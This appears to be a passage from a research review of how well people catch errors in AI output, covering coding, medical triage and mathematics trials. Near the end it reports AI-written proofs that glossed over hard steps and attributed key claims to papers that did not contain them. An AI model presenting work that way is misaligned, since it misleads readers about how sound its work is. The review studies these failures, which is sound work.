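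Instead of relying on such cues, non-experts can look things up. Rein and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works using GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave the questions to highly educated people from other fields, who had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. These non-experts got 34% right, when guessing would have given 25%. Experts in the relevant field got 65%. Most everyday claims are easier to look up than these questions, whose writers tried to make them impossible to answer by searching. The task also differed from checking an AI's answer, because participants had to find the answer themselves.

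### Mistakes that experts miss

Experts also follow bad advice. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions offered to some physicians, chosen at random, while the others were offered suggestions without errors. Physicians offered the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger than the overall difference.

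These doctors were misled despite their medical degrees and a course on AI, which seems to conflict with the skin study, where clinicians resisted wrong advice. The kind of error may explain the difference. The image model's mistakes in the skin study were not designed to fool anyone, and doctors could check them against the picture. The trial's errors were planted in text, and the doctors had only written descriptions of the cases to check them against. The trial also had no lay participants, who might have done much worse.

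Business consultants made similar mistakes in the 2023 "jagged frontier" trial. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave BCG consultants a business problem that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong, because solving it required combining a spreadsheet with subtle remarks in interview notes. About 84% of the consultants working without AI answered correctly, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to do so. The problem was ordinary consulting work, so the consultants whom the AI misled were working in their own field.

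The best source for a detection rate among experts is *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026). The researchers built an AI system that grades teaching videos, then recruited 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The graders then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had replaced some of its scores with ones at least two points off. After the researchers discarded unclear cases, 26 planted errors remained.

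The graders caught 44% of the AI's scoring errors and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. If people with these rates checked a model with a 20% error rate and discarded every output they objected to, about 13% of the outputs they accepted would still be wrong. That is an improvement, but not enough to justify calling the work safe because an expert had looked at it.

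The graders gave their own scores before they saw the AI's, and they seldom changed them afterwards, whether the AI was right (17% of the time) or wrong (21%). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise bad output without acting on it, but a grader who recognised a planted error had no reason to change their own score. The planted errors did very little damage, even though the graders failed to object to more than half of them. Of the roughly 65 scores that graders changed after seeing a planted error, 17% moved towards the error and away from the correct score, or about 11 cases out of 312.

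The study also shows how narrow expertise can be. One video on cell division said that DNA is copied at the start of the division, but the cell has already copied its DNA by then. The AI flagged the mistake, while all 12 graders had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge. The graders were experts in teaching but not on this point, and adding more of them would not have helped.

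Even scientists checking an AI's answers about their own papers can miss errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists did this and readily noticed wrong or incomplete answers, but they missed some subtle fabrications and faulty citations until they worked through a list of 20 common types of error. These findings come from observation and interviews, so there is no detection rate.

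In one example from the same project, an AI answered a question about how engineers had tested a set of microphones before putting it into use. A language-model developer noted that the answer lacked detail and left out crucial information. A scientist who knew the project saw that it also got the order of the tests wrong. A reader without that knowledge could notice that the answer was incomplete but could not tell that the order was wrong.

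It is hard to say from these results how much better experts are at noticing mistakes, because none of the studies gave lay people and experts the same outputs and counted the errors each group caught. Where researchers compared people with more and less knowledge on the same task, as with the chest scans and the machine-learning program, those with more knowledge did better. The 44% from the grading study is a reason not to assume that experts catch nearly every error.

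### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People defer less to an AI when they form their own judgement first. Zewe reports that users of the skin-disease model deferred to it more if they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis. The researchers suggest having users commit to an answer before showing them what else to consider. The graders of teaching videos worked in this order, which may be why so few moved towards the planted errors. Answering first doesn't fully protect people, because the radiology readers had also worked through the cases alone first, and four out of five still accepted the wrong tumour.

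Another drawback of the method is that a non-expert's first answer may be little better than a guess. If a person is right half the time and the model is right 80% of the time, the person will usually do better to accept the model's answer. In Bo and colleagues' study, four of the five students with the best results led the work in at least half of their exchanges with ChatGPT, asking specific questions to test their own ideas. But students who led were also more likely to reject good advice, while those who let ChatGPT lead more often followed bad advice.

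## Whether using the tools teaches people to check them

If people learn a subject by using AI on it, they may need an expert to check their work only at the beginning. But finishing more tasks with an AI doesn't show that someone is learning, because the AI can complete a task for a person who never understands the result and is no better at judging the next one. To measure understanding, researchers have to ask people about the work they have just handed in or test them without the AI. The BCG trial tested people without the AI and found no gain in knowledge.

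### Finishing a program without understanding it

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, measured completion and understanding separately. They gave 54 computer science students at two American colleges up to 50 minutes to build a web-based variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. They randomly assigned 27 students to use a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others got a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

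The researchers had an AI model score each game against 15 rules that the students hadn't seen, such as whether a player could place a symbol on an occupied square. The model's scores agreed almost perfectly with one researcher's on a sample of 20 games. Students with the agent finished sooner, and their games met more of the rules. In the chatbot group, students who had done better on an earlier web-programming quiz also wrote more accurate games. In the agent group, weaker students' games were as accurate as stronger students'.

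Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code, which they could no longer see apart from short excerpts.

| Question about the student's own code | With agent | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these named parts does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

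The averages across the four types are about 67% with the agent and 84% with the chatbot. In both groups, students with weaker quiz results understood their code less well.

The largest gap is in recognising one's own snippet, but that depends mostly on memory, and a reviewer doesn't need to do it. The gap in explaining what code is for is more worrying, because someone who doesn't know a function's purpose can hardly tell whether it works correctly. But the two groups were equally good at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their program behaves. If people do learn this, they could test a program sensibly without understanding its code, as the Bucharest teacher did with her school-trip app.

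Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their games. This time everyone used the chatbot, and the researchers scored the results against 12 rules. After adjusting for quiz results, those who had used the agent earlier scored about 4 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. These students did no worse than the others on average, although the paper says that agents don't prepare users to extend their code. The researchers' analysis suggests that starting from better games roughly made up for understanding them less.

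Some habits were associated with better understanding. Of the 27 agent users, the 25 who copied the task's requirements into a prompt at least once averaged 65% on the questions, while the nine who turned requirements into technical instructions averaged 74%. The six students who accepted edits automatically by sending their next prompt averaged 62%. The seven who approved changes file by file averaged 78%, which was still below the chatbot group's average. These more careful reviewers also knew more to begin with, but the pattern held when the researchers controlled for this.

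Asking the agent to explain the code was not associated with better understanding. The six students who did so scored only 64% on average, perhaps because the most confused students were the most likely to ask. More encouragingly, students' ratings of their own understanding matched their scores fairly well, so they had some idea of when they didn't understand the code, though most still preferred the agent.

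### Engineers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people who use AI acquire a skill they can apply elsewhere. The study recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. None knew Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that handle several operations at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with it. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution on request, and the other had no AI. Everyone knew a quiz would follow, and they took it without AI.

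In its published account of the trial, Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The AI group's average was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower in relative terms, though Anthropic describes it as 17% lower. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can work out why code fails, the skill closest to checking an AI's work. Engineers without AI made more mistakes during the task, including some about Trio itself, and the researchers think these engineers learned from fixing them.

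The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| Use of the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes on task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
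| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers without AI. Their ways of using the assistant seem to have preserved learning without adding to it. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the top rows may contain the more curious or capable engineers.

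The bottom row is the most relevant to non-experts because Fawzy and colleagues found that they tend to respond to errors by asking the AI again. The four engineers who relied on the AI this way got the lowest scores and took the longest.

### Answers and hints

Other trials have found that people with AI do better than people without it, but do worse once it is gone. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment, and those without it scored 69%. On a quiz about the content immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 41% and the other group 53%. Twelve of the 29 students who had used AI could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 who had not used it.

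The harm may depend on whether the AI gives answers or hints. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a randomized trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% but had no statistically detectable effect on exam scores. Students who used it had apparently learned no more than those without AI, despite doing much better in practice.

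*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among adults recruited online. In the better controlled of its two experiments on fractions, 585 people did 11 problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. The AI group solved 71% of the last three, and the others solved 77%. Most of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and these people solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. People again chose how to use the AI, but the groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand.

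Three fraction problems are a narrow test of lasting skill, especially as participants earned nothing extra for solving them. Some people may just have lost patience when the assistant was removed without warning. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the control group, but the researchers had screened out more of the weaker participants from the control group, which made the comparison less fair.

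### Trials in which AI improved learning

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) provides the best opposing evidence from an ordinary chatbot. Its participants were more like non-experts than the engineers were, because most knew little about the topic they studied. The 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to read about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay, and a randomly chosen group was allowed to use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the group allowed AI averaged about 63.5% and the other group 56.3%. A week later, the averages were 53.9% and 50.0%.

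About 70% of the students who could use AI did so. The researchers used chat logs to classify 61% of these users as working with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, and 9% as having it do the work. Most of the rest did both. Students who had the AI write for them handed in better essays at first, but lost that advantage when they wrote another essay without AI a week later. Those who used it as a tutor kept their gains.

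These results may differ from Shen and Tamkin's because people handed different work to the AI. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching, which is a good way to learn facts about carbon capture. An engineer who hands over the coding gives up the practice that teaches debugging. The two studies also used different tests. Students who know more about carbon capture should catch more mistakes in an AI's report on it, but Contractor and Reyes didn't test that.

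The largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to around the 60th percentile.

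Instructors decided what those tools should teach and adjusted them during the course. Experts were even more involved in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 British secondary pupils in which expert tutors checked each of the AI's messages and could revise it. Pupils with an AI tutor solved 66% of new problems on later topics, compared with 61% for those with human tutors alone. Both trials show that AI can teach well, but neither tested people working without an expert.

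A good tutor has to do more than withhold answers. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 132 beginner programmers one of four AI teaching assistants. Students gave the lowest ratings to the one that had full context and taught by asking questions, and they said it helped them less with their tasks. Fan describes another trial, with 329 students, in which novices often failed to act on feedback that only prompted them to reflect. Beginners may need someone to tell them what is wrong before they can learn from it, and without supervision the AI would have to do that reliably.

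### People with no training in the field

None of these trials followed non-experts who used AI at work for months. The students had courses designed to teach them, and the engineers already knew Python. People with less background might learn less. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later work without it, but not junior lawyers'. Contractor and Reyes also cite Cruces and colleagues, who found that adults with less education kept some of their gains on a later task without AI, so people who start with the least may still learn something.

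In Fawzy and colleagues' survey, which is the most direct evidence on non-experts, the length of time people had been vibe coding had almost no association with how often they checked the code. Each step up the survey's scale of vibe coding experience multiplied the odds of more frequent checking by 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.18), compared with 1.15 for each step up in weekly hours of coding without AI. Yet 46% of those with no programming background never coded without AI, and people in this group were less likely than novices to say they used vibe coding to learn. Longer-standing vibe coders were less likely to respond to an error by prompting again, so practice may improve some habits. Respondents were surveyed only once and reported their own behavior, but the results give an employer little reason to expect that a year of vibe coding will turn staff into competent reviewers.

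People seem to get better at using the tools. In Anthropic's March report, longer-term users were more likely than newer ones to refine their work with Claude over several turns, and less likely to hand over a task outright. *Can you feel the vibes?* (Gama, Calegario and colleagues, 2025) reports on a one-day vibe-coding event for 31 undergraduates, some from subjects such as film and literature. Participants improved their prompting and newcomers gained confidence, but they engaged little with core software engineering practices. The study did not test what they could do without AI. Over-reliance could get worse if users become more confident without getting better at checking the output.

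Non-experts could instead learn to use AI as a tutor, but the habit may not last. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), students on an introductory programming course received brief instruction in writing prompts that help them learn. Depending on the type of instruction, their scores for specifying the AI's role rose by 46 to 60 percentage points immediately afterwards. On a later question about an unfamiliar topic, the scores were only 5 to 23 points above their starting level. At work, people would also have to keep asking for explanations when it is quicker to ask for the finished product.

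## Why people with a good model can do worse than the model alone

People who never learn to check an AI's work could still do well if they reliably got the model's best answers. But they have to work out what to tell the model and then decide what to take from its reply, and a right answer can get lost at either stage. LLMs now do extremely well on tests such as medical licensing exams, but these avoid both problems by giving the model a complete, well-organised question and scoring its reply directly. Answers lost at these stages may explain why models working alone outscored the novices using them on most of Zhang and colleagues' biology tests.

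### Medical advice for members of the public

The most detailed evidence comes from a randomised trial that *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what they would do. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios, which covered common conditions such as gallstones and pneumonia, and had agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

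Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming every condition they considered relevant. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the one run by Britain's National Health Service. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

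| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

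On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. According to the paper's abstract, participants with a model did no better than the control group on either question. They were significantly worse at naming conditions, where the control group had 1.76 times their odds of being right. If a third of the people using a model named a relevant condition, that ratio implies about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly on the course of action. About 43% of all responses on that question were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. Still, GPT-4o's users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes.

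The 60-point gap in naming conditions probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a longer answer had a better chance. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model can easily name more. Answer length didn't affect the scores for choosing a course of action, because everyone had to choose one option, and the gap there was only about 12 points. The models alone chose the wrong course of action about 44% of the time, so even perfect communication would have left many participants with the wrong decision.

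Participants were also paid £2.25 to play patients. Someone in real pain would probably try harder and could answer questions about symptoms the scenarios don't mention. But a real patient also has to notice which sensations matter, and the scenarios listed these for participants.

### Two descriptions of the same headache

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Two participants described the scenario to GPT-4o and got opposite advice. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, gives the messages.

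The first participant mentioned a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light, but did not say that the pain had started suddenly. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room, fluids and painkillers. The second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst they had ever had. GPT-4o warned of meningitis or a brain haemorrhage and told the participant to go to an emergency room.

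Both the participant and the model contributed to the first result. The participant omitted an important fact, but the message included the stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and GPT-4o could have asked how the headache began. Bean told OPB (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026) that people "don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model". Doctors are trained to ask about symptoms a patient might not think to mention.

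A good suggestion doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Bean and colleagues illustrate the trial with a participant with the same headache who learns from the model that it might be meningitis. The participant names meningitis, which was on the doctors' list of relevant conditions, but chooses urgent primary care. On the trial's scale, that option is for people who don't need hospital treatment, so someone who acted on that answer would have gone to the wrong place.

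### Where the right answers got lost

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario described severe stomach pains lasting an hour but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion. Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

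The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model started with a right answer, then added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. Another reply told someone in Britain to call the Australian emergency number. Participants could sometimes recover from such mistakes. One participant asking about kidney stone pain corrected Llama 3 after it misread the symptoms, and reached the right conclusion.

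Across all conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, 26 points less often than when they had the full scenario. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one, a further drop of at least 34 points. More than half of the total drop therefore came after the model had mentioned a right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were right, so participants did little better than they would have by picking from the models' suggestions at random.

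These figures suggest that the model could improve results only by a limited amount by asking better questions. If such questions had raised the share of conversations that mentioned a relevant condition to 95%, and half of those had still led to a right final answer, about 47% of participants would have named a relevant condition. That is roughly the share my estimate for the control group implies.

 

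### Benchmarks and simulated patients

Developers usually test medical models with exam questions. Bean and colleagues compared each model's score on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions with the results of the people using it, and found that the two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

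Simulated patients were not much better at predicting how real people would do. The researchers gave GPT-4o each scenario and told it to play the patient in everyday language. It named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the human participants. Its results for the course of action only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard, and its results for conditions did not predict this at all. A company that tests a health chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss problems real users have.

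### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

The model's advice can also be wrong when it has a full description of the case. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how urgently the chatbot recommended seeking care. The study had no lay participants; the researchers themselves entered 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. For each version, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department.

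In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It also recommended too much care in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases, though it never recommended an emergency department for them. It showed a crisis-line banner for only 4 of 14 other descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts, and not reliably for the more serious ones.

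The 52% comes from 64 responses to four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), each with and without test results. It therefore doesn't estimate how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, none of the 128 responses understated the urgency.

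OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". Each test was a single message, which told the chatbot to pick a level even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, too easy, because real users leave out symptoms. Both points are reasonable. A conversation lets the model ask for missing facts, but in the trial with members of the public, the model never got them in many conversations.

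In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave one version of each of the 60 descriptions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergency descriptions, the models understated the urgency in 17% of responses with the original format. With the cases rewritten in a patient's words, they did so in 21% of responses when limited to a one-letter answer and 50% when allowed to answer freely.

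Much of the 50% came from graders having to convert free-text answers into categories. The models typically told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to an emergency department if certain signs appeared, which the graders had to classify as care within 24 to 48 hours. A physician who reviewed 23 free-text answers from the whole set rated 20 as safe and did not agree that the asthma case necessarily required an emergency department. The researchers tested the models outside the ChatGPT Health product, which might behave differently.

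About 60% of all free-text answers made the decision to seek more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. This is sensible advice for someone who can follow it, but telling a person with diabetes to go to hospital if their ketones are high helps only if they can measure ketones and understand the result. Neither study tested whether patients would do this correctly, and Bean and colleagues' participants lost most of the right answers when acting on the model's reply.

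### Newer models and systems that ask questions

The models in Bean and colleagues' trial date from 2024. The Star reports that OpenAI told the New York Times its current models answer health questions much better and are roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. But in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' tests, only 37% of free-text answers included a direct question to the patient. The share ranged from 17% for Claude Opus to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash.

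The evidence is mixed on whether newer models give better advice on their own. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 versions of ChatGPT on 45 cases. The best version was right 78% of the time, and newer versions were not better overall. More recent models did fairly well in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested them on breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

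Some systems ask questions first, as doctors have long done, to try to recover what patients leave out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, which interviews patients before suggesting a diagnosis, with 100 people who had urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE chose its questions based on the possible diagnoses and the information still missing, then summarised what it had gathered so that the patient could correct it.

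AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. This suggests an AI can get enough information from real patients to produce a useful list. But the study had no control group, and the clinic had already screened out emergencies. The patients' own doctors saw AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced the diagnoses the researchers later used to score it. A physician also watched every chat and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards, so the study can't show what patients would have done with the list on their own.

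Other studies of question-asking systems also don't measure whether users reach better decisions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Webster, Virmani and colleagues, 2025) found in a randomised study that people rated an AI that sought more context as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one, but people can like an answer without making a better decision. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a symptom checker to test whether follow-up questions improve accuracy. It measured whether the AI's top five diagnoses included the right one, not what the user concluded.

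Newer systems probably get more of the relevant information from users. But none of these studies compares members of the public using a current model with that model alone, so they don't show whether people have become better at using the model's replies.

### Novices in a physical laboratory

In laboratory work, a person also has to carry out the model's advice by hand. In Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, few novices completed the core tasks, with or without AI. There were only nine successes in total, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

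The clearest gain was in growing cells in culture, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (80% against 62.5%), but leaving out those who dropped out makes the comparison less reliable. The AI group also finished this task about six days earlier. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. AI therefore seems to have helped people start and make progress more than it helped them finish.

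Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before the trial, but people still struggled to get accurate answers to specific questions. On one task, the models often gave incorrect details. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but chose the right ones about as often. The trial didn't test the models alone on the same questions, so we can't tell how much of the trouble came from the models and how much from the way people used them.

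### When a person's changes lower accuracy

If the model alone is more accurate than a person using it, giving the person more control can make the results worse. Suppose a user replaces every answer they doubt. If *p*, *d* and *f* are the error, detection and false-correction rates, as before, and *r* is the share of recognised errors that the user replaces with a right answer, accuracy changes by

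$$p\,d\,r-(1-p)f$$

If a model gets 5% of answers wrong, a user who changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones lowers accuracy by 9.5 points, and fixing every one of the model's errors would regain only 5. If the model gets 44% wrong, changing 10% of its right answers to wrong ones lowers accuracy by 5.6 points, but catching 30% of the errors and fixing half of those raises it by 6.6. The same user habits can therefore slightly improve a poor model's results and worsen a good model's.

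Experts can lower accuracy in this way too. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which doctors used AI models. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the other two, doctors did better with AI than without it, but not clearly better than the AI alone. An expert may not improve on the AI's results if they overrule its right answers or overlook useful ones.

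These results don't mean that a patient should leave the decision to the model, because the model alone in Bean and colleagues' trial worked from a complete description written by doctors, which patients at home don't have. A user can paste in a written exam question without adding anything, but someone with stomach pain has to supply the facts, and someone who wants software has to explain what it should do, so what they write inevitably influences the answer.

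Expert review and better questioning also fix different problems. A doctor who read only the gallstones conversation might find indigestion a plausible explanation for an hour of stomach pain. Asking where the pain was and how often it came would have been more useful than checking the reply. But more questions might not have helped with the asthma case in ChatGPT Health, where 13 of 16 responses understated the urgency by the study's standard even when the description included test results. Some of those responses mentioned a warning sign in the results and then played it down, and a doctor could have challenged that.

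## Whether tests, proofs and AI reviewers can replace the expert

People often ask a chatbot about their health because they have no doctor to ask. Some supporters of unsupervised use argue that non-experts need a reliable check, but that it doesn't have to come from a human. The strongest automatic check is a formal proof. Weaker ones include tests, instructions that an expert writes once for everyone, and review by another AI.

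### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Recent AI mathematics mostly uses a language called Lean. The author writes the theorem and its proof as Lean code, and a small core program, the kernel, rejects the proof unless each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds, so someone who can't follow any of it can still trust the result.

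Authors can leave gaps in a Lean file by writing "sorry" in place of a missing step or by declaring an unproved claim to be an axiom, but a program can list both. *ProofVMM* (2026), a proposal for auditing Lean proofs, cites four criteria from the mathematician Buzzard. The code must build cleanly and prove exactly the stated theorem, an independent kernel must accept the proof, and the theorem must match a trusted statement of the problem. A computer can check the first three, but somebody who understands the mathematics has to supply or approve the trusted statement.

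A perfect check has a detection rate of 100%, so no wrong proof gets through, however often the model fails. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the best of five AI models solved 2 of 68 open problems on a budget of $300 per problem, and a formal check confirmed every solution. Someone with no mathematical training could have run the same experiment if an expert had written the formal statements. That person would have spent money on the 66 unsolved problems without being misled by a wrong proof.

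### Amateurs and open problems

Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, used AI to solve a problem that professionals had failed to solve. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that he gave GPT-5.4 Pro a single prompt containing problem #1196 from a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Each set has a score, and Erdős conjectured that the highest possible score falls to exactly one as the numbers in the set grow. Price did not know the problem's history, and said that the model "came up with what looked like a right solution".

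Price sent the answer to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student, who recognised its importance and alerted experts. One of them, Jared Duker Lichtman, described the raw proof as "quite poor" and said that an expert had to work out what it meant. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that Barreto used a company's software to translate the proof into Lean and certify it automatically, which was possible for few AI proofs at the time. Price could therefore have learned from Lean that the proof was right, but he needed other people to explain it and recognise its importance.

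Other amateurs have succeeded too. The Ramanujan Challenge, which ran in July and August 2026, set ten research-level problems about formulas for constants such as π. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one person with no higher mathematical education solved a problem more simply than the organisers had. In both cases, experts had already written down the question, an advantage that everyday work lacks. Entrants to the Challenge could also check the formulas numerically before trying to prove them.

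### How often unchecked proofs are wrong

Of the 137 proofs submitted for the Challenge's eight main questions, reviewers judged 54 correct, 30 partial and 53 seriously flawed. About 61% were partial or seriously flawed, even though the entrants had thought them worth submitting. The entrants included professionals and amateurs, so this figure isn't an error rate for non-experts.

The best systems make fewer errors than weaker ones when they work alone. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, had thirty experts grade five systems on ten problems in October. The best system, which makes many calls to OpenAI's models, solved nine. GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven, and every answer from a system using an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) contained major errors. Someone who accepted every answer unchecked would have been wrong up to 10% of the time with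 the best system and up to 30% with GPT-6 Astra. The true figures may be lower because systems could decline to answer, and the scoring penalised wrong answers.

Wrong proofs can be hard for an outsider to recognise. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's previous round, in which experts refereed 39 AI proofs. Many of the proofs set out routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones. In some, a key claim was attributed to "standard arguments" or to papers that didn't contain the result. To a reader who can't tell which steps are hard, such proofs would look careful.

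### Proving the wrong statement

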